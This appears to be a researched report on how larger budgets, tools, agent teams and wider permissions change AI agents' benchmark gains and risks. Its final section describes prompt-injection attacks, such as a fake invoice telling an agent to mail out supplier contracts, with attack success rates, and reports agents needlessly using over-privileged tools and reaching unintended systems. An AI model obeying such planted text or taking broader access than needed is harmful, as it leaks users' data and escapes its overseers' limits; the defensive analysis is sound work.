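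Even a leaked answer can be useful outside a test. A student who asks about an old exam question benefits when the agent finds the published solution. But searching for published answers won't help with a question that nobody has answered publicly, such as why one customer's payment failed. For that kind of work, a developer should assume that a gain on a public test overstates the benefit of internet access, and compare the agent with and without access on recent or private questions.

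## What do larger budgets and additional agents buy?

A larger budget helps most with long searches and large programming jobs, where an agent with a small budget has to stop before finishing. In Anthropic's tests, adding more agents raised scores by a few points and cut waiting time several-fold, at a higher cost. On some other tasks, the gains stop before the highest budget setting, and on one coding test the highest settings lowered the score.

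### How testers vary a budget

Testers can limit how many tokens or tool calls an agent uses, how long it runs, or how many agents work at once. A token limit can be much larger than the context window because the harness can compact the context. On BrowseComp, for example, Anthropic let a single agent with a one-million-token window use up to 10 million tokens per question.

All Things How describes two controls that Anthropic offers developers for limiting an agent's usage. A hard cap applies to each request and is hidden from the model. A task budget sets an advisory target for the whole job and shows the model a running countdown. An agent with a countdown can save enough of its budget to write an answer, whereas a hidden cap may stop it halfway through.

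Recent Claude models also have an effort setting with five levels, from low to max, which influences how much the model reasons and how many steps it takes. The setting doesn't fix the number of tokens, so testers set the level and then measure how many tokens the model used.

Results under time limits are harder to compare because they depend partly on the hardware. Anthropic notes that on Terminal-Bench, a model on a slower server completes fewer steps before time runs out.

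Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of cost, so that each doubling takes up the same distance on the chart. A linear scale from $0.10 to $20 per task would crowd the cheap settings together at one end. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means that each doubling of cost adds the same number of points, so each of these gains costs twice as much as the one before, even though the line can look like steady progress. If every doubling adds ten points, going from $1 to $2 gains ten points for one extra dollar, while the same gain from $8 to $16 costs eight extra dollars.

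### The return on one doubling

The gain per doubling of cost is

$$r=\frac{s_2-s_1}{\log_2(c_2/c_1)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores at costs $c_1$ and $c_2$. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on FrontierBench, the set of 74 hard terminal tasks, provide an example. The model scored 25% at low effort and 44.4% at extra-high effort, the level below max. At low effort it wrote 64% fewer output tokens. If cost is proportional to output tokens, the higher setting cost 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as much, which is 1.47 doublings. The return was therefore 19.4/1.47, or about 13 points per doubling. (The real bill also includes input tokens, so this is an approximation.)

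The later points cost more than that average. Suppose an average attempt at extra-high effort costs 100 units. Low effort then costs 36 units and scores 25 points, or 1.4 units per point. Extra-high effort costs 64 units more and adds 19.4 points, or 3.3 units per additional point. Max effort scored 43%, which Anthropic considers the same as the extra-high result within noise.

A developer can also spend the budget on repeated attempts. On WebArena, Anthropic found that a second attempt raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed at least once by 3.7 percentage points, and three further attempts added only 2.3 points in total. Someone then has to work out which attempt succeeded, which is easy when the agent has written a program that has to pass a set of tests but much harder when it has written a report.

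### Longer searches

Search tasks can use a large budget because an agent that hasn't found the answer can always try another query. When Anthropic raised the BrowseComp limit for Opus 4.6 from one million to ten million tokens, accuracy improved meaningfully. The model didn't reach the limit on most questions, so the gain came from the hardest ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. An agent has to detect that its approach isn't working and try a different one, or it will use the extra tokens to repeat the same mistakes.

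OpenRouter measured the effect of a search budget more directly by limiting how many rounds of searching Claude Opus 5 could do on BrowseComp:

| Search rounds allowed | Correct | Wrong or unanswered | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 64.2% | – |
| 5 | 66.5% | 33.5% | 13.2 |
| 25 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 9.7 |

The gain per doubling fell, mainly because the model had fewer questions left to get right. The first fivefold increase removed about half of the failures, and the second removed two thirds of the remaining failures. These figures don't show that the model had run out of useful searches by round 25. The largest budget cost $0.99 per question.

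*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its 621 questions require facts from several sources, such as maps, company filings and medical databases. For GLM-4.5, an open model, accuracy in finance, biology and video generally rose with more tool calls but levelled off after about eight, and sometimes fell after that, which the researchers attribute to redundant results.

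The figure of eight calls probably depends on the model and its tools. Du and colleagues found that most tool results contributed little to the answer, and another call helps little if its result is likely to be just as unhelpful. GLM-4.5 is also much weaker than Opus 5. The plateau may also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. If an agent makes more calls when it is stuck, the runs with many calls will contain the hardest questions, so their low accuracy doesn't show that the additional calls were useless. OpenRouter avoided this problem by testing the same questions under different limits.

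### Long projects in several runs

ProgramBench gives an agent a working copy of a program and its documentation, but not its source code, and tests whether the agent can write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the SQLite database. Anthropic used 166 of the 200 tasks and left out the others because even the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests.

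Opus 5 worked on each program in five successive runs. Each run started with an empty context and up to one million tokens, and continued from the previous run's code. The share of hidden tests passed rose from 83% after the first run to 93% after the fifth. This is about 4.3 points per doubling of the token allowance, but only 17 points remained to be gained after the first run, and the later runs gained ten of them.

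The last few failures can matter a lot, because a database that passes 93% of its tests may still lose data. The result also doesn't separate the benefit of more tokens from that of a fresh context. A fair comparison would give one continuous run five million tokens, with compaction, and check whether it reaches the same score.

A newer model can replace much of this additional budget. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 71% to 84% over five runs, while Opus 5, released three months later, scored 83% after one run. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting matched the best score of Opus 4.7, which came at that model's highest setting.

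### Teams of agents

Anthropic tested two ways of dividing work among copies of Opus 5. In a team of equals, every agent sees the whole task and has the same tools. The agents exchange messages, and one of them coordinates the work and submits the answer. In the other set-up, a lead agent creates helpers, gives each one its own instructions, and keeps working while they report back. In an earlier version of this set-up, used for Opus 4.8, the lead had no search tools and had to wait until all its helpers finished.

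| Model | Set-up on BrowseComp | Score | Gain over one agent, in points | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Five equals | 85.4% | 1.1 | about 5 times |
| Opus 4.8 | Lead that waits for helpers | 88.5% | 4.2 | – |
| Opus 5 | Ten equals | 93.6% | 3.1 | 5.9 times |

The ten-agent team scored 3.1 points higher than the single agent, making about a third fewer errors. The cost rose with the number of agents. Five agents were 5.6 times as fast as one, but doubling the team to ten made it barely faster.

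Five agents can work more than five times as fast as one because the speed-up combines parallel work with a shorter maximum run. The single agent could work through ten million tokens one after another, while each team member had to stop at one million. Anthropic calculated these times by converting tokens to seconds at fixed rates, adding the time spent on tools, and taking the slowest agent's total. This removes the effect of busy servers, but a user's actual wait may differ.

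The ten agents had a combined limit of ten million tokens, the same as the single agent, so a higher limit can't explain their better score. A team probably does better because its members can follow different leads at once, while a single agent may use most of its tokens on a wrong candidate. The team still uses more tokens on average because the single agent rarely reaches its limit, while several agents start reading even when the question is easy.

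A team of agents also saves more time on harder questions. Anthropic ranked the BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had solved them. On questions those models had solved in every attempt, five copies of Opus 4.8 were no faster than one, probably because coordinating took as much time as sharing the work saved. On questions they had solved in fewer than half of their attempts, the team was typically about three times as fast. A developer usually can't tell in advance which questions are hard, but could start with one agent and add others if it hasn't finished after a few minutes.

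Teams saved less time on programming. On ProgramBench, five copies of Opus 5 reached a 60% pass rate 2.2 times as fast as one agent. Each copy worked on its own version of the code and had to combine its changes with the others'. Parts of a program depend on one another, so an agent may have to wait for a colleague's work or rewrite its own to fit, while two agents checking different candidates for a BrowseComp question rarely get in each other's way. (The next section covers attempts to predict when a team will help.)

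### When more effort stops helping

The table shows how scores on five tests changed with the effort setting. The first row comes from All Things How and the FrontierBench row from Anthropic. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the scores on the two ARC-AGI tests, which are sets of visual puzzles. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers AA-Briefcase, a test of office work scored on the Elo scale used in chess.

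| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| FrontierBench | Opus 5 | 25% | – | 39% | 44.4% | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Opus 5 | – | – | 97.5% | – | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 5 | – | – | 88.3% | – | 90.4% |
| AA-Briefcase | Opus 5 | – | – | 1606 | 1693 | 1720 |

Opus 4.7's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 55.4% to 54.7% at max effort, which is weak evidence that too much reasoning hurts performance. Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.8 confirms the 54.7%, but the 55.4% comes from second-hand summaries of the Opus 4.7 system card. Even if both are right, the difference is fewer than 20 of the 2,500 questions and could easily be due to chance. The gains from more effort did shrink, from 5.4 points for the first step up to 2.2 for the third.

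On AA-Briefcase, ratings kept rising up to the maximum effort setting. On the usual Elo scale, they imply that extra-high effort would beat high effort in about 62% of comparisons, and max effort would beat extra-high in about 54%. A task at max effort cost $17.79 on average, so going from extra-high to max makes sense only when a slightly better result is worth the money.

The clearest case of a larger budget doing harm comes from FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution scores zero if it has a fault the project's maintainers would reject, and otherwise gets a weighted score for quality. On the main set, which contains the 100 hardest tasks, Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score declined above high effort.

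Anthropic attributes the decline to the model making more changes than the task required, such as reorganising nearby code. The grader penalises these changes even when they are improvements. A maintainer may also object to them, because each one takes time to review. A short instruction to stay within the scope of the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks, so the larger budget had not made the model worse at programming.

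Other explanations for the decline seem less likely. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version also gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet. Longer runs might break that rule more often, but an instruction about scope would not have fixed that.

Published scores can hide such a decline. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best average. A developer who chooses the maximum effort may therefore pay more for a worse result than the published one.

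A larger budget also helps more when the agent can use it to check its work. In BenchCAD, the computer-aided design test, a model writes code to reproduce a part shown in pictures. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gained more from additional effort when it had tools for inspecting its output than when it could only reason. On both BenchCAD and the chart-reading test Chartography, the model with tools scored much higher at the same or lower cost. A model that can't see the part it has designed can miss a mistake even after reasoning for a long time.

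### Money that the agent can spend

The costs in these tests are what the developer pays to run the model. An agent could also be given its own money to buy a document, rent a faster computer or hire a person. None of the experiments in this section varied such an allowance, so they don't measure its effect.

The gain would probably come in steps instead of growing with each doubling. Suppose the invoice agent can't identify the printing firm's parent company without a $15 extract from a company register. For this task, a $10 allowance is useless, $15 is enough, and $100 adds nothing more. A tester could measure the effect by giving the same agent the same tasks with different allowances and recording its success rate and what it bought. The token budget would have to stay the same, because an agent that can buy an answer needs fewer tokens to find it.

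## Can the gain be predicted before access is granted?

A developer can often predict which of two set-ups will do better, but not by how much. The strength of the model, the harness it runs in and the structure of the task all affect the gain. The most ambitious attempt to combine these factors in an equation explains little more than a third of the variation in success rates, and its predictions of the best design were wrong for all three newer models in its own follow-up test.

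### Stronger and weaker models

*Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and its stronger successor GPT-5 mini, on 15 benchmarks with the same two toolboxes. The ordinary toolbox had 13 tools, such as web search and image analysis. The better one, OpenTools, had 42, including narrow programs such as maze solvers. For each benchmark, the models got a subset of tools that suited it, so the gains below are for well-chosen tools. The models ran in ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

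| Gain over no tools, in points | GPT-4o mini, ordinary toolbox | GPT-4o mini, better toolbox | GPT-5 mini, ordinary toolbox | GPT-5 mini, better toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and puzzles | 10.1 | 23.6 | −1.2 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Science | 4.1 | 6.8 | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Medicine | 8.4 | 14.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Assistant tasks (GAIA) | 8.7 | 23.0 | 30.6 | 34.5 |
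| Average of all 15 | 7.1 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The weaker model gained more on average, even relative to its room for improvement. With the better toolbox, it gained 28% of the points it had been missing, compared with 17% for the stronger model.

With the ordinary toolbox, GPT-5 mini's average score rose by 0.7 points (1% of its score without tools). Its score on GAIA more than doubled, but its average on the other 14 benchmarks fell from 77.2% to 75.8%. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss both changes.

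Tools didn't always help the weaker model either. In a second harness, which plans each step before carrying it out, the ordinary toolbox slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's scores in mathematics (from 43.8% to 42.9%) and on GAIA (from 5.5% to 4.7%).

### When access replaces skill and when it requires it

Access to tools makes up for a model's lack of skill when a tool does the part of the task that the model would get wrong. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles shown as pictures, GPT-4o mini scored 39.7% with the ordinary toolbox and 77.1% with the better one. GPT-5 mini scored less than that, 71.7%, with the ordinary toolbox. A model with a suitable solver only has to recognise the type of puzzle and enter it correctly.

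The gap between models also narrowed when Gillespie and Perry shortened the list of tools. Their three models had F1 scores of 27.9, 32.2 and 36.2 on real users' requests with the full catalog, and 44.4, 45.5 and 46.0 with a shortlist of 20 tools. The model with the lowest score gained most, because the shortlist left it with much less choosing to do.

A tool such as web search leaves more to the model, which has to decide what to look for, judge the results and plan the next step. GAIA's tasks require this, and on them the stronger model gained more than the weaker one with either toolbox. The same reasoning explains why models that search badly gain less from internet access, and why the weakest model in SkillsBench gained least from expert instructions.

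A developer can therefore estimate the gain in advance by asking what the agent will still have to work out once it has access. If the invoice agent gets a tool that returns a firm's parent company, almost any model that calls it will find the right name. With a web browser instead, the agent has to suspect that the firm has a parent company before it will look for one.

This also suggests which gains will last. A stronger model may soon do without a solver or calculator, as GPT-5 mini nearly could in mathematics, but it is more likely to still need access to a mailbox or this week's prices.

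### The same model in another harness

Dang and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini in the simple loop, the planning harness and a team harness in which a planner divides the question among specialised agents and a verifier checks their results. The ordinary toolbox raised the model's average score by 0.7 points in the loop but lowered it by 2.4 points in the planning harness and 1.8 points in the team harness. The better toolbox raised the score by 4.6 points in the loop, 2.3 points in the planning harness and 1.7 points in the team harness.

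The best harness also depended on the task. With the better toolbox, the team harness had the lowest average score of the three but the highest on GAIA, at 66.1% compared with 55.9% for the loop. In SkillsBench, the same model also gained more from skills in one harness than in another.

The ranking of the toolboxes was much more stable than the size of the gain. OpenTools beat the ordinary toolbox in all five pairings of model and harness, and in all five groups of tasks within each pairing. A test in one harness may therefore show which toolbox to choose for another harness, though it can't show how many points that toolbox will add.

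These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the tools. The baseline was a single prompt without tools, so the agents had both tools and extra steps in which to reason. Running each harness with its tools switched off would show how much of the gain came from the extra steps.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 reports from practitioners, concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, and that improving one part often fails to improve the final result. For example, Kher and colleagues' shortlist helped GPT-5.4 choose the expected tool but did not help it complete more requests. A forecast based on a better tool, or a better choice of tools, can therefore overestimate the gain on the whole task.

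### Why a team helps on one task and hurts on another

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on task structure, tested the effect of adding agents. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, after one discontinued model was dropped from two benchmarks. All the designs had the same tools, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

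In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others exchange messages.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% |
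| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

The average change across all the benchmarks and team designs was close to zero. A developer who relied on that average would miss both the 28-point gain in finance and the 40-point loss in Minecraft.

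The transcripts suggest why the results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two tasks didn't need their own agents, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In finance, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

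A single agent scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the best team of agents beat it by 28 points on Finance Agent and by less than one point on Terminal-Bench. The single agent's score alone therefore couldn't have predicted how much a team would help.

Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score, but it barely distinguishes Finance Agent (0.407) from PlanCraft (0.419). It would also be a poor basis for a forecast because the researchers based it partly on how teams had performed. The more useful guide is whether the work divides into parts that can proceed separately. A developer can judge this in advance by asking whether two people could share the task without constantly waiting for each other.

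### An equation for team performance

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to their results. Its main terms are

$$\hat P = 0.430+0.126\,I+0.166\,t+0.250\,b+0.040\,a-0.236\,ab-0.096\,ET+\dots$$

Here $\hat P$ is the predicted success rate, $I$ is the model's score on a general intelligence index, and $b$ is the success rate of a single agent. $T$ is the number of tools, $t$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of tools, and $a$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. $E$ is efficiency, calculated as success divided by the relative number of turns. The dots stand for 13 further terms, mostly about communication and errors. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average, so $T = 1$ means one standard deviation above the average number of tools, not one tool.

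The terms containing $a$ sum to $(0.040-0.236\,b)\,a$, so adding agents raises the prediction only when $b$ is below 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, they expect a team to do little better than a single agent, or worse.

The 45% figure is rough. A value of 0.17 should be slightly above the average single-agent score, which was about 46%. The rule also holds efficiency and communication constant, although both change when a team replaces one agent.

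The statistical support for the rule is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The rule depends on the product $ab$, and after correcting for having only six benchmarks, an effect of $ab$ at least as strong as the one they found would arise by chance about 10% of the time. They call the rule their most robust finding because the coefficient on $b$ stays significant after the same correction, but that coefficient mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

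They also report that the rule held in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In their table, the best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, and in only one of the seven others. However, each score comes from just 20 tasks and has a typical margin of error of 20 points. Even if teams made no difference, the best of four scores this noisy would tend to beat a low single-agent score and fall short of a high one.

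The number of tools varied only between benchmarks, from two on Terminal-Bench to 16 on Workbench. The coefficient on $t$ therefore compares different kinds of work and doesn't show whether an agent would do better with more tools on the same benchmark.

### How well the equation predicts

The equation explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates on combinations left out of the fitting. At 0%, it would do no better than always guessing the average. An equation with only four coefficients, based on the model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%, so the other 16 coefficients added almost nothing. An earlier abstract of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gave a figure of 51.3%, based on 180 combinations and four benchmarks, so the fit got worse when the researchers added two more kinds of task.

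The equation did better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87% of the left-out combinations. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's announcement of the research, describes this as success on 87% of "unseen tasks". The paper's claim is narrower, because the left-out combinations came from benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to. The researchers acknowledge that predicting success rates on an entirely new benchmark remains difficult.

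It also failed to pick the best design for newer models. Kim and colleagues tried it on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash:

| Model | One agent, predicted | One agent, actual | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual | Best team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 45% | 56.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 52.1% | 36% | 56.0% | 44% | 50% |
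| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.1% | 34% | 56.0% | 40% | 48% |

The equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Its predictions were identical because the models had the same score on the intelligence index, yet the best team added 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each of the Gemini models. General intelligence scores can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model will gain from working in a team.

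The single agent's actual score was more informative here, since the two models that did worse alone gained more from a team. But a developer has to run the agent on the tasks to get that score, and could then run a small team on the same tasks to measure the gain directly.

The extra work was easier to predict than the benefit. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a centralised team took 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

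### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with ten points on a test of web research. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a tool. If a model without the tool would need training computation $C'$ to reach the same score, then

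$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

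Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompting methods, agent harnesses and other techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Training a model further to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers took their figures from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark doesn't mean the model has become better in general.

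These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains would change as models grew, and noted that some techniques work only in large enough models. At least one of the gains seems to have disappeared since. They estimated that asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. In Dang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-5 mini to do this lowered its average score from 73.5% to 71.5%, probably because it already reasons well without being asked.

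The same tests allow a rough modern comparison between adding tools and upgrading to a stronger model, although not in units of computation. OpenTools raised GPT-4o mini's average score from 42.2% to 58.2%, about half of the way to GPT-5 mini's score without tools, so the upgrade helped more on average. On GAIA, the tools helped more than the upgrade, since GPT-4o mini scored 28.5% with them and GPT-5 mini scored 21.4% without any.

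### Average success and dependability

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may still be unreliable at a task it has to repeat. If each run independently has an 80% chance of success, the probability that five runs all succeed is $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. But an agent could also average 80% by always succeeding on 80% of its tasks and always failing on the rest. A developer could then learn which tasks to give it.

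Claude Opus 4.6's WebArena results (68% of tasks on average, 74% at least once in five attempts) are closer to the second case. If every task had the same 68% chance, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once. Let $x$ be the share of tasks that succeeded every time, and $s$ the average number of successes, between one and four, on the tasks that succeeded only sometimes. If the 68% average covers the same five attempts, then

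$$5x+s\,(0.74-x)=5\times 0.68.$$

The share $x$ must therefore lie between 44% and 67%. With equal chances on every task, it would have been only about 15%.

More access could make an agent more or less consistent. A calculator returns the same answer every time, while a web search may return different pages on different days and give the agent more ways to make mistakes.

Dang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on this point. They ran each agent three times and reported how much its score on each benchmark varied. With the better toolbox, the average standard deviation across the 15 benchmarks fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini in the simple loop, and from 1.6 to 1.0 for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini in the team harness, it fell from 2.1 to 1.4. Better tools may therefore make results steadier, but three runs give a very rough estimate. The researchers report no such figures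 for the models without tools, so the results can't show whether having tools at all narrows or widens the variation.

An agent's benchmark score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, its total will usually stay within about four points of 80, but it will complete only about 33 of the tasks five times in a row. A better test would run the same model many times on each task, with and without the access, and compare the shares of tasks it completes every time.

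Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose failures resemble those of the intended use. One success in five may be enough when tests can identify the version that works, but an agent that sends payments has to be right every time. Five successful trials are weak evidence of such reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of only 55% would pass all five about 5% of the time. A developer would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a success rate below 95% with the same confidence.

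## How does the risk change as access widens?

The harm an AI agent can do depends mainly on which permissions it holds at the same time. Reading private files, reading text from strangers and sending messages are each useful and often fairly safe alone. If an agent can do all three, an attacker may be able to trick it into sending out the files. Current frontier models seldom fall for such tricks or exceed their instructions unprompted, but both still happen, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered systems that nobody had meant them to reach.

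### Permissions that are harmful in combination

If the invoice agent can read the company's files but can't send anything, a malicious instruction might confuse it but can't make it leak a file. If it can send mail but reads only what its user types, it may send a bad email, but no outsider can tell it what to write.

Once the agent can read files, send email and open incoming messages, anyone who knows the company's email address can send it text to read. An attacker could send a fake invoice with a line asking the agent to attach all supplier contracts to its reply. If the agent complied, it would use all three permissions, opening the message, reading the contracts and sending them to the attacker. A manager who reviewed the permissions one at a time would probably approve each of them, because the task needs all three.

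The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with $n$ tools has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of tools, which is 10 pairs for 5 tools and 1,225 pairs for 50. The number of groups of three rises from 10 to 19,600.

Most of these combinations are harmless. A calculator and a weather lookup do no more damage together than apart. Suppose that of 50 tools, six read private data, four read outside text and three send data out. Then 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 of the 19,600 groups of three contain one tool of each kind. Adding another calculator creates 50 new pairs and no new dangerous group, while adding a fourth tool that sends data creates 24. A reviewer can therefore sort 50 tools by what they do and never look at most of the combinations. (The numbers are invented.)

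The sorting is hard because one tool can do several of these things. A mailbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers. A function that reads web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests goes to the website's server. An attacker can plant text that instructs the agent to put private data in that address. An agent with only a mailbox and a page fetcher may therefore have the whole dangerous combination, and a terminal with an internet connection can provide it by itself.

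Attackers can also do harm without stealing data. If an agent reads outside text and can make payments, an attacker can try to get it to pay a false invoice. If the agent can delete files, a single malicious message could lead it to delete them.

### How often does planted text work?

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the content of every page it opens as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train the model not to follow instructions in the rest. But the model has to tell the two apart each time, and it can get this wrong. An ordinary mail program doesn't have this weakness because it displays the text of an email without acting on it.

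Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads the page. An attacker therefore doesn't need to choose a victim.

The most independent current test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Anthropic and other developers built it with Gray Swan, a security company, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or moving money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked against several models.

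Anthropic ran the comparison itself. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so that difference probably doesn't favour Claude.

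Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their methods. The attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. The rates below are for models using extended reasoning.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
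| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

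Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally hard to attack in coding, but in a browser Mythos 5 was eight times as easy to attack as Opus 5. A developer who gives a coding agent a browser therefore can't assume that it will resist attacks there as well as it does in coding.

The attacks also succeed unevenly. In the browser test, about 48 attempts worked against Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios where more than 40% of attempts succeeded. A user whose situation resembles one of those scenarios faces a far higher risk than the 3.7% average.

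The safeguards in the last column check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also block dangerous actions. They stopped every browser attack on Opus 5, but the test had only 129 scenarios, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

These attackers could practise on the test scenarios, and nobody noticed their failed attempts. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, but they can reach many agents at once. If a million agents read a page whose planted instructions work 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 will obey them.

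Wider access exposes an agent to more text planted by attackers, and it makes each successful attack more harmful because the agent can do more.

### Agents that use more privilege than they need

An agent can also create risk with no attacker involved, by choosing a broad tool where a narrow one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple question about a calendar. The agent can answer it with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. Both tools give the right answer, but the broader search also brings emails from strangers, and any text planted in them, into the agent's context.

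Yang and colleagues built ToolPrivBench to measure this habit. It contains 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each task the agent had three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which was enough to complete the task. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then removed doubtful cases. This check is essential because picking a broad tool is sensible when the narrow ones can't do the job.

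The simulation also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The agent had five turns and could respond to a failure by retrying the tool, trying another narrow one or switching to a broad one. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

They tested eleven models. The overall rates in this table follow from the rates they report for five kinds of risk.

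| Model | Cases with needless use of a broad tool |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |

Six models misused broad tools in more than 30% of cases, and three did so in less than 10%. Model size explains only part of this difference, since Qwen3.5-397B is about 50 times as large as Qwen3-8B and still misused broad tools in a third of cases.

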